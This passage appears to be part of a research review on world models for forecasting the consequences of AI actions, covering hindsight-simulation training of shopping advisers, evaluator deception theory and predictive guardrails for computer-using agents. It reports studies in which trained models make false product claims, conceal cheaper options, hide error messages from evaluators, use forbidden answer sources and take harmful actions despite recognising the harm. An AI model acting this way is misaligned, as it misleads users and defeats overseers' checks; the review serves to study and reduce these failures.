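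| Advice | Customer's action | Foresight value | Hindsight value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 | −1 |
| "None of them has 8K" | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator prefers the false claim when relying on foresight and the truth when relying on hindsight. The world model is slightly wrong here, since the real chance is zero, but it still ranks the two answers correctly.

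Telling evaluators to think about the long term doesn't solve the problem, because they still have to predict how the advice will turn out. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had raters rank advice separately for what the person would want now and for what would help them later, and it describes the later help as "anticipated rather than observed".

### Training on simulated purchases

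Liang and colleagues built three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Every conversation was about three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The adviser saw the full list, but the customer had to ask about it.

The advisers were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, predicted the outcome and rated the advice, so even the "human feedback" in the ordinary version came from a program. As a check, the researchers gave each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The larger model's shop preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true rate of agreement with the majority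 of about 70 percent.

The evaluator received one of two kinds of preview. **Partial hindsight** gave only some of the facts, such as whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement. **Oracle hindsight** gave all of them.

The researchers then measured how customers actually fared. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 for a television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,438 scores 0.77. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

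| What the evaluator saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight from the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An adviser that sent everyone home would score 0 for utility. Ordinary training therefore produced an adviser much worse than none, despite nearly perfect satisfaction, while hindsight training produced one modestly better than none. Ordinary training also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurants and courses.

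*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), measured how ordinary training changed the adviser's claims about the cheapest product. When the adviser had no information about whether the product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there 20.9 percent of the time before training and 84.5 percent after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The researchers also estimated what the adviser "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had left its grasp of the facts mostly intact but had weakened the link between those facts and its claims.

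Training also increased the harm from true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Such a statement was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards.

### Two hundred shoppers

The main human study had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a Llama-3-8B adviser trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant learned what the product must have, chose which questions to ask, read the adviser's prepared answers and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also keep or return the product, and the study used this choice to measure regret.

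| | Ordinary training | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a shop that surveyed customers at the end of each chat could not have seen from the ratings that one adviser was far worse. Immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with utility under ordinary training but did under hindsight training, presumably because customers had more accurate information when rating the adviser.

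These differences are large and come from real people, but the participants were shopping for an assigned need and learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes. The study therefore shows how people revise a rating when they learn one decisive fact, but it can't show how they would feel after using a product for a year.

Training with hindsight on shopping alone also improved the adviser's average score on a general test of hallucination (stating false things as fact). The score was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after ordinary training.

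### When errors in the preview matter

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the adviser tells the customer. The adviser therefore gains nothing by trying to distort them. Their test with a weaker world model, the adviser's own, supports this, since it still delivered about 93 percent of the improvement in utility.

The argument is right about the motive. In the television example, the adviser's wording can't raise the −0.80, provided the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. But the advice still determines which product the customer buys, and therefore which of the model's errors affect the hindsight value. If the model gave the television a 60 percent chance of having 8K, the false claim would have a hindsight value of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Training would reward the claim because that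 value is higher than the value of leaving with nothing. If the model overrated one brand, training would favour advice that sold that brand, even though the adviser had done nothing to influence the forecast.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this problem by defining a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, but also derives a "safe horizon" within which planners can avoid a weaker form of the problem. An adviser that can say anything has a very large set of policies. The weak world model probably did well in the shop because it had the easy task of judging whether a product has a feature.

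The independence argument also covers only half of the simulation. The other half predicts what the customer will do after hearing the advice. To do this the model has to read the conversation, so its errors can depend on the adviser's wording. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that agents trained with a simulated user can adapt to the simulator's quirks, so their training rewards rise while their real competence falls. Making the simulated user more varied reduced the problem.

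Simulated customers also differ from real ones in ways that matter for advice:

- In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with real people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones, which volunteered information and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes.
- In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers completed tasks about as often as people but chose different products. Language models acting as judges overestimated how satisfied people were.

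The title of another comparison with real purchases, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), points to a third difference. In the television example, walking away is the only good choice. If the simulated customer bought something regardless, the honest answer would also score −1, and training would no longer favor it. The 95 percent match with human purchases suggests this was not a serious problem in Liang and colleagues' shop, but it could be in a less tidy one.

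### The dishwasher nobody mentioned

Even a perfectly accurate preview can omit something important. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The adviser trained with partial hindsight tells the customer that only A qualifies, and the customer buys it.

The preview correctly shows that the dishwasher has adjustable racks. It leaves out B, so the customer cannot know they overpaid by $180. Mentioning B might not have earned the adviser a better rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage an adviser to conceal or misstate prices. Oracle hindsight includes the other products, so it would expose the omission of B.

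But oracle hindsight would show only what happened to the customer. The maker of option B lost a sale because of a false statement, and neither the preview nor the utility score counts that loss. The score depends on whether the customer bought something, whether it met the stated need, and how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. It leaves out sellers, other buyers and everything that happens after the customer checks the product. It would miss a dishwasher that breaks after two years, or a delivery van that blocks a bus lane.

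The previews also omit effects that build up over many customers. Suppose an adviser sends a million people to the cheapest product that meets their stated needs. Manufacturers might respond by cutting costs on things customers rarely ask about, such as how easy the machine is to repair. Each preview would still accurately show a satisfied buyer with adjustable racks, even if the machine was worse. A more accurate world model wouldn't help if it only predicted whether the product met the buyer's stated needs.

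In the paper's mathematics, the "human" can be a group or an institution, so U could include other people's losses once someone has decided whose losses count.

The paper also proves a result about longer previews. If the evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the estimated difference in utility between two advisers is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount per step and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in one step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500, when the largest possible difference is 100. So longer previews help. But the limit shrinks because discounting gives late events very little weight, as it did with the impact penalties. It covers only what happens after the preview ends, with no allowance for mistakes in the simulated steps or for people whom U leaves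 out.

Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single question to a world model may not capture a process with many stages, and that the same outcome can be good for one customer and bad for another. They suggest simulations that adapt to the situation and to the person.

*ShiJianBench* (2026) moves towards measuring longer-term consequences, though it tests advisers and does not train them. It follows simulated clients as they receive investment advice, act on it and see the results, and it scores the effects on their investments and risk as well as the value to the business. The market data are fixed records of past fund prices. If an adviser told every client to sell the same fund, the sales would not change its price, just as the bus timetable stayed fixed in the van's model. The benchmark can therefore show a bad investment by one client, but not a panic in which many clients' sales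 push the price down.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who judge what an agent has done from an incomplete record. Liang and colleagues distinguish this from their own problem, which is about predicting the future. But a simulated outcome is also an incomplete record, so Lang and colleagues' results apply when an evaluator bases a rating on one.

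Let J be the true average value of an agent's behaviour, and J_obs the average value that evaluators would give it from what they can see. The two differ by the evaluators' mistakes:

J_obs = J + (average overestimate) − (average underestimate)

Ordinary training searches for the behaviour with the highest J_obs. If it finds one that looks better than the truly best behaviour (higher J_obs) but is worse (lower J), then overestimates must have risen, underestimates must have fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case **deceptive inflation**, where the agent looks better by misleading the evaluator. They call the second **overjustification**, where the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. They prove that at least one must occur if the same events always produce the same record.

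They illustrate both with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In one example, the agent can hide error messages. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, training favours hiding them. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message. If the evaluator is too suspicious of a missing message, training favours filling the log with details the evaluator would prefer not to read.

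Lang and colleagues prove that designers can sometimes correct for this if they know exactly what evaluators believe when they see each record, but not always. Suppose two outcomes look identical and the evaluator thinks them equally likely. The ratings then depend only on the average of the two outcomes' values, so values of 1 and −1 fit the ratings as well as 100 and −100. Even unlimited ratings won't show which pair is right unless comparisons in other situations separate the two outcomes. For example, if no preview ever shows whether bus riders were delayed, designers may never learn from the ratings how much the evaluator cares about the delay.

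In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine which behaviour was best. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) further develops the theory of evaluators' beliefs.

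Larger experiments support the basic concern. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that agents rewarded during training only for the visible result of a question-answering task came to use a forbidden source of answers almost every time.

Designers can also target the evaluator's beliefs directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures how far a conversation misleads the listener. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the alternatives, and training on it substantially reduced deception. Such training could discourage an adviser from hiding the cheaper dishwasher, because hiding it leaves the customer falsely believing that only one model has adjustable racks. But a customer who never thinks about the bus riders has no false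 belief about them, so an adviser could score perfectly on this measure without mentioning the delay.

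## Computer-using agents: written forecasts of long-term risk

A written forecast could include the bus riders' delay even if the system's designers had never thought about riders. Several recent safety systems use such forecasts to check computer-using agents. Before the agent acts, a language model predicts the action's consequences in writing, and a program uses the prediction to allow the action or send it back. Developers call these systems predictive guardrails.

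### What changes when the forecast is prose

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's current action. This has the same form as s′ = f(s, a), with text in place of numbers. The observation might be the output of a command or the next screen on a phone.

The leaking truck's planner could represent oil only if someone gave it a fluent for oil. A language model, however, can write "the auditor will not be able to trace these payments" or "this may break data-protection law" without being given a variable for auditors or laws, so it passes the first of the three tests for almost any harm that people can put into words.

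A world model that forecasts in text can write that an action will damage a later audit, but it can just as easily write that the audit will go smoothly. To forecast the harm, it has to produce the warning for actions that would damage an audit and omit it for actions that wouldn't. A model that produced this warning for every file deletion would mention the harm every time, but its warnings would be useless. The model also has to select which effects to include, because any action has countless effects and a forecast of a few sentences leaves out nearly all of them.

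Training on observations improves forecasts of long-term risk only a little. The training target in *Qwen-AgentWorld* is the observation that came next. After a command that deletes log files, that may be just a new line in the terminal, so a model could predict it perfectly without having learned anything about audits. Most of what the model has learned about auditors comes from the ordinary text it was trained on earlier. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that such training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons.

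### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cleaning up log files, which looks reasonable at the time but makes a future audit impossible because nobody can trace what happened. A guardrail that checks only whether an action looks reasonable now would miss this. In another example, an agent upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the whole system.

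SafePred uses a language model as the world model and checks each proposed action in five steps:

1. **Inputs.** The model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's current plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of written safety policies. A language model extracts most of the policies from documents beforehand. The designers add one more, which requires every action to serve the task.
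2. **Short-term forecast.** The model describes what will change on the screen, such as which window will open.
3. **Long-term forecast.** The model describes what the action means for the rest of the task. It does this in one go, without simulating the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable when screens can change unexpectedly. Zidan and colleagues likewise report that language models' forecasts become much less accurate as rollouts get longer.
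4. **Comparison with the policies.** The model lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why. The violations determine a risk score between 0 and 1.
5. **Revision.** If the score is above a threshold, 0.7 in the published examples, SafePred blocks the action. The model explains the problem and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and tries again.

Suppose a user asks for more disk space and the agent proposes deleting a folder of old logs. The short-term forecast is that the folder will disappear and the free space will grow. The long-term forecast might be that an auditor will later find no record of who changed the accounts. If a policy requires the company to keep such records, SafePred blocks the deletion, and the agent might clear temporary files instead. But the model could instead predict that the deletion will free the space and complete the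 task. Without a policy on records, nothing would stop the deletion in that case, since it serves the task. *SafePred* uses this example to motivate its method, but none of its four detailed case studies is about deleting logs.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and a larger Qwen model generating the forecasts. OS-Harm covers both attacks on agents and mistakes agents make on their own, while WASP covers only attacks. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that checks actions against written policies without forecasting.

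| | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Safety checks often make agents finish less work, so the rise in completed tasks is striking. Some of it may come from a newer model guiding GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. When a small model trained on larger models' forecasts did the forecasting instead, the agent followed policies in 94 percent of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 23 percent.

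It is also unclear how much the forecasts improve the detection of risks. Chen and colleagues had several guardrails label recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6 percent of the time, and the two best guardrails without forecasts were right 89.5 and 89.4 percent of the time. A gap of one point suggests that much of SafePred's advantage on WASP comes from the advice it gives after blocking an action. (They class all of WASP's risks as short-term, so this comparison can't show what forecasting adds for slower ones.)

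### What "long-term" means in SafePred

The prompt for the long-term forecast includes questions about whether the action moves the task forward, helps or blocks later steps, or causes irreversible changes or obstacles. One of the prompt's examples is closing a document without saving it. The forecast therefore mainly covers the period until the agent finishes the task. An answer about irreversible changes could mention the auditor, but the prompt includes no question about who else the action might affect or what could happen next year.

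In one case study, an agent is about to run a command that needs an administrator's password, and the model predicts that the agent will guess the word "password". The long-term forecast is that the login will probably fail and the task will stall. According to a separate risk assessment, the guessed password could also end up in a log where others might see it. SafePred blocks the action for violating a policy against arbitrary decisions, and the agent then waits for the user to type the real password.

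To test for long-term risks, Chen and colleagues selected 44 tasks from OS-Harm, apparently 22 tasks and a variant of each. They looked for actions that would make later problems harder to detect, create hidden security weaknesses, make human review harder, or pursue a measure of success instead of the real goal. These criteria are sensible. Deleting logs, for example, would meet at least two of them.

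| Guardrail, on the 44 long-term tasks | Followed policies | Completed task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 |
| SafePred without the long-term forecast | 41 | 10 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |

These counts come from the published percentages. The paper lists SafePred's task completion on the 44 tasks as 35 percent, but this repeats the figure for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. The results for the other 56 tasks imply that SafePred completed 11 of the 44, or 25 percent.

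On these tasks, the long-term forecast led the agent to follow the policies in three more cases and complete one more task. The agent already followed the policies in 41 of 44 tasks without any guardrail, so the test left little room for improvement. A language model judges whether the agent broke a policy during the task, but nobody checks whether a predicted harm would have happened later.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms. SafePred's good results are therefore evidence that it helps agents follow written rules during a task, but they don't measure whether it can foresee what an auditor will need in a year.

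### A guardrail without words

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores risk without a written forecast. It compresses the history of a run into a latent state, predicts the next one and calculates two risk scores from that prediction. One is for an action that would cause a hazard immediately, and the other is for a run that is drifting towards one. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a work folder and later create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. Depending on the scores, DreamGuard lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it.

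DreamGuard learned from runs in which annotators had marked the first hazardous action. Training also treated the steps just before that action as partly risky, with earlier steps counting less. On new runs from the same benchmark, called SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs and 3.7 percent of safe ones. SafePred intervened in 37.0 percent of unsafe runs and 44.4 percent of safe ones. DreamGuard had an advantage because it trained on similar runs, and the test may have been small, since the percentages would fit only 27 runs of each kind. On three other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught at least about twice as many unsafe runs as SafePred, but it raised many more false alarms on two of them. Each check takes DreamGuard about 0.025 seconds and SafePred more than seven seconds.

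DreamGuard gains this speed by giving up the open vocabulary. It can report a high risk but not who is at risk or why, so a reviewer has nothing to assess. It also learns only from hazards that annotators marked within a run. On SafetyDrift, successful interventions came an average of 3.6 steps before the hazard, which is early enough to help stop a public link but much too short a lead time to predict an audit.

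### Forecasts up to six actions ahead

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the forecasts separately from the decisions that agents make with them. They gave seven models recorded runs from two simulated environments, HarnessAudit (digital office work with rules about tools and information) and IS-Bench (household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan). Each model saw the history and the next proposed action, then predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would be risky and which rules it would break.

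The forecasts covered at most six recorded actions in the office environment and three in the household one. Both counts include the proposed action, so the forecasts extended at most five actions beyond it. In an example from the paper, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing personal data and then acknowledges that it is done. The correct answers for the four actions are no, no, yes and no. To get the third answer right at the start, the model has to predict that the agent will publish the data, but not what will happen to the people whose data are exposed.

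Accuracy can be misleading in such a test because most actions are safe. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model flags three of the risky ones and no safe ones. Its accuracy is 93 percent, but its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is 30 percent.

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in several models, whose recall dropped sharply after the first action although their accuracy stayed about the same. These models also became worse at naming a rule that the action would break. However, Qwen-AgentWorld's recall was fairly steady when it forecast the later action directly, and some models recovered at the third household action. Models often had better recall when given the full rules for the task than when given rules from other tasks or general safety advice. This suggests that models find risks more easily when someone has already described them.

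Five actions can pass in a minute or two, so the weak results at this range are a bad sign for forecasts about next year. Some slow harms may still be easier to predict than an agent's fifth action. The test requires a model to guess exactly when a particular agent will break a rule, while predicting a slow harm may depend on general knowledge, such as the fact that auditors need records. These runs can't show whether slow harms are easier to predict, because they end long before such a harm would appear.

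### Advice and vetoes

Zhao and colleagues tested how forecasts affect safety by running four agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, forecasts were advisory, and the agent could request one and ignore it. In the third, forecasts were binding, and a program blocked any action forecast to be too risky until the agent proposed an acceptable one. The table gives safety adherence scores in the office environment, where 100 means no recorded violations.

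| Agent | No forecasts | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured the Qwen agent without forecasts twice more, for comparison with other forecasting models, and it scored 78.79 and 77.40, so differences of about two points may mean little. In all three comparisons, however, Qwen's safety fell by 3.4 to 5.9 points with advisory forecasts and rose by 2.7 to 8.3 points with binding ones.

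Agents asked for advice in only 25 to 47 percent of the office runs. When they did, they nearly always changed their next action, but at most 20 percent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. A forecast that misses a harm can also do damage if the agent takes it as permission. In one run, an agent asked about a compliance report it was ready to file. The forecast listed no violations and gave a risk of zero, so the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark then recorded a violation of a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

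Binding forecasts raised safety adherence for every agent in the office environment, but the agents processed more than six times as much text as they did without forecasts. Binding forecasts also lowered GLM's task completion from 85.7 to 77.3. In the household environment, they raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20 to 33 percent but lowered it for the other three agents. Such a veto can help, but not reliably enough to assume it will work in a new setting.

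### What happens when the forecasts are wrong on purpose

If a guardrail works because of what its forecasts contain, then spoiling them should make the agent less safe. Zhao and colleagues tried this with binding forecasts in the office environment. In one version, they kept the original verdict on each action but replaced the explanation with unrelated text and removed the suggested alternatives. In another, they inverted the forecast, so that a warning became an approval and an approval became a warning. They also replaced forecasts with facts by trying each action in a copy of the environment. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

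| What the guardrail used | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Original verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The inverted forecasts got the highest safety score because they stopped almost all the work. If a model judges 90 of 100 proposed actions safe and 10 risky, the inverted guardrail blocks the 90 and allows the 10. The agent still breaks few rules because it can't, for example, publish private data if it can't first open the file and write the report. With inverted forecasts, the Gemini agent had a perfect safety score of 100 but completed only 4.7 percent of its work. A safety score is therefore almost no evidence of forecast quality unless it is reported with a completion score.

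Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents do not faithfully use the content of forecasts. The inverted version is weak evidence for this, since the collapse in completed work shows that the program followed the verdicts closely. The version with unrelated explanations is a better test. Qwen remained just as safe without a meaningful explanation, so the verdict alone seems to have been enough. But its work completion fell by 10.5 points, presumably because it no longer had guidance on what to change. GLM followed the same pattern, while Gemini became both less safe and less productive. Meaningful explanations therefore helped all three agents complete their work, but improved safety only for Gemini.

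The trial runs gave the guardrail correct information about each action's immediate result, yet Qwen was no safer than with ordinary forecasts. Knowing an action's immediate result cannot prevent a violation that emerges later in the run.

### When the forecast contains the harm and the action goes ahead

In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the model's assessment still mentioned the live strip but added that "the hazard is manageable via pouring technique and mug placement" and set the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The agent poured, and the run failed the safety check.

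The model could describe this hazard and predicted it correctly, but gave it too little weight to prevent the harm. *SEAM* measured, on a larger scale, a similar gap between recognizing harm and avoiding it. In a typical task, an agent has to book a hot-tub session for a pregnant client whose doctor has advised against hot water. When researchers showed several reasoning models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, the models answered "stop" for 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks. As agents, the same models carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harmful tasks, mostly ones for which they had answered "stop".

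Where a warning appeared made a large difference. Two versions of a DeepSeek model still took the harmful action in 0.9 to 17 percent of runs when the warning was in the user's instruction, and in 7.4 to 58.3 percent when the same sentence was in an email on the screen. Within each range, the rate depended on the version and on whether it reasoned first. A guardrail that only adds its forecast to everything else on the screen may therefore have little effect. The Claude and GPT models in the study caused harm in at most 3.6 percent of runs, though some also left much of the harmless work undone. Zhao and colleagues did not test these models, so their agents may make worse use of forecasts than the best current ones would.

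Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They altered each model's internal activity so that it judged a forbidden action more harshly. The judgement changed a great deal, but the preference for taking the action hardly moved. At the standard strength, it shifted only 1 to 4 percent as much as when they altered the choice of action directly. Making a model better at recognising harm may not be enough to change what it does. *JANUS* (2026) takes a step towards closing this gap by training a guardrail's forecasts according to how much they improve its safety judgements.

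In SafePred and in Zhao's experiments, the reviewer is a program that compares a score with a limit, so the results do not show how people would read the same forecasts. The closest human evidence is the study by Hossain and colleagues, in which people approved or denied an agent's actions. The consequences shown on screen came from a log of past events, so they were true. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with the stated consequence than with the plain log, approving 7 of 30 unsafe actions in each case. The link between deleted logs and a failed audit is a chain of this kind, and a person reading a forecast of it would also have to decide whether to believe the forecast.

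## Simulated societies as world models

Whether deleted logs lead to a failed audit depends on what auditors do, just as the route cut in the van example depends on what riders and a bus agency do. A language model can simulate such reactions as well as describe them. Researchers assign it hundreds to millions of roles, let the simulated people respond to events and to one another, and count the outcomes. If this worked well, a reviewer could see how a city might react to a plan before anyone carried it out.

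### What a simulated society contains

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called Light Society. Each simulated person has a fixed profile based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with details such as country, age and social class. The simulator also tracks changing details, including the person's memories, beliefs, goals, location and social ties. Everything that happens is an event in a queue. For each event in turn, a language model receives the person's profile and what they can observe, and returns an action, which may add new events to the queue. At the end, a separate program adds up the results.

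In such a simulator, a bus rider might be a nurse without a car who remembers three late buses this week, expects another tomorrow, and decides each morning how to get to work. Running a language model for a billion such decisions would take too much computation, so Light Society trains a small network to imitate the language model's answers and uses that network for most decisions.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, set out what any simulator of this kind has to do at each step:

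1. A visibility rule determines what each person observes.
2. A scheduler picks the people who act now.
3. Each of these people chooses an action, based on what they observe and what is on their mind.
4. The simulator updates everyone's memories and beliefs.
5. A transition rule works out the new state of the surroundings and of the network that connects people.

A simulated society still has the form s′ = f(s, a), but s now includes people's minds, their relationships and the settings of institutions, such as how strictly the city enforces a bus lane. The language model mainly generates people's choices. Designers have to specify the rest of the simulation, and each of their decisions can change the result.

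### A conversation, a population and an institution

Researchers use the term "social world model" for models of very different scope. In *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model covers a single interaction. It records the surroundings and what each person perceives, does, believes and wants, then predicts the others' next actions and the resulting state. Writing conversations in this form helped language models keep track of who knew what. On one test, OpenAI's o1 answered every question about a conversation correctly 62 percent of the time with this form and 42 percent without it. Such a model might predict how one rider will react to an apology for a late bus, but it contains no ridership figures.

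A world model can represent a population without modeling individuals. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, model collective belief directly. The model's state is a question, such as who will win an election, and the question's recent daily prices on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. Given a news event, the model predicts the next day's price. On data from the market Kalshi, it improved on baselines such as GPT-5.5 by 4 percent at predicting whether a price would rise or fall. Yu and colleagues caution that if the news is a reaction to the market, the model predicts what will follow but does not identify what the news causes. Prediction markets also exist only for questions people want to bet on, and few people would bet on whether strangers will each lose a minute of their time.

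Neither kind of model includes the bus agency's power to cut the route. Modeling that power requires an institution whose rules can change. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the simulated people and their payoffs fixed and changed only their trading rules. This shifted outcomes about as much as switching between very different families of language model did. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), simulated people who share a limited resource can also revise their own rules.

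### Several possible replies to one offer

*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DSWM, a small language model that predicts several possible replies, the probability of each and what would follow. The paper gives the example of a seller who can ask $90 or $80 for an item, where the buyer has a 60 percent chance of accepting $90 and a 90 percent chance of accepting $80. A model that predicts only the most likely reply predicts acceptance at either price, so it favours $90. But the expected revenue is 0.6 × 90 = $54 at $90 and 0.9 × 80 = $72 at $80.

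The training data came from saving a conversation at one point, taking the same action from there 50 times and letting other language models reply. Similar replies were then grouped, so that acceptances went in one group and counter-offers in another. A group's probability is its share of the 50 replies, and its value is the average result for outcomes such as revenue, trust or leaked secrets. The largest groups each keep a sample reply as a description, and the rest go into a leftover group with no description.

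An agent using DSWM proposes up to four actions. DSWM predicts the groups of replies to each, and a program calculates the expected outcomes. The program removes actions whose expected downsides, such as lost privacy, are clearly greater than the lowest among the proposed actions. It also removes any action that another one matches or beats on every measure. The agent then sees the expected outcomes and the two most likely replies for each remaining action, and chooses one.

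Pham and colleagues tested DSWM in five settings: negotiations with restaurants and home contractors, open-ended role-play, scenes adapted from film and television, mediation between several parties, and groups whose members hold private information. The last two were not in its training data. DSWM had the best average on 13 of 15 measures. The table shows how well customers did in the negotiations.

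| What the agent used | Customer utility |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 180 |
| One predicted reply | 206 |
| Average of 30 simulated continuations | 256 |
| DSWM, same type of training as the two rows above | 261 |
| DSWM with further training | 273 |
| The same model, most likely reply only | 244 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the range of replies matters, because they come from the same model. DSWM also uses less text than repeated simulation, about one-sixteenth as much as 30 continuations in the role-play setting.

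Every partner in these tests was a language model, and Pham and colleagues have not tested whether the results carry over to people. Software calculated the negotiation results, but a language model judged most of the other outcomes, such as whether a character reached its goal. One author checked 400 transcripts by hand. The forecasts stop when the conversation ends and cover only its participants, so a restaurant's neighbours could not appear in them.

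Pham and colleagues state that the filters "are not safety mechanisms". A filter can pass a risky message even when a safer one is available. Suppose one message has a 2 percent chance of revealing a customer's address and another has none. If a leak carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalties are 0.02 and 0, and both messages pass a filter with a margin of 0.05. Rarer leaks may not appear in the forecast. If a reply occurs 1 percent of the time, the chance that none of 50 samples contains it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent.

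### Forecasting real events

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian et al., 2026) tested models' forecasts against five real events, including a dispute at a university library, a conflict between the United States and Iran, and the American tariff escalation. It replaced names and shifted dates so that models could not answer from memory. At 25 points in each story, a model received the news and social media posts up to then. The model then estimated the probability that certain things would happen within a set period, often between 7 and 90 days, and predicted the dates of events up to 90 days away.

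Always answering "50 percent" scores 50 on the probability questions, and always guessing the middle of the right 30-day period scores about 50 on the date questions. Among six models, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 75.0, and the lowest score was 63.4. Newer models may do better. For anyone who wants warnings, the models' tendency to underestimate real events is more worrying than their scores. On average, they gave events that happened a probability of only about 60 percent and events that did not happen about 24 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the events that happened about 46 percent. A forecaster this cautious will rarely raise a false alarm but will understate many real harms.

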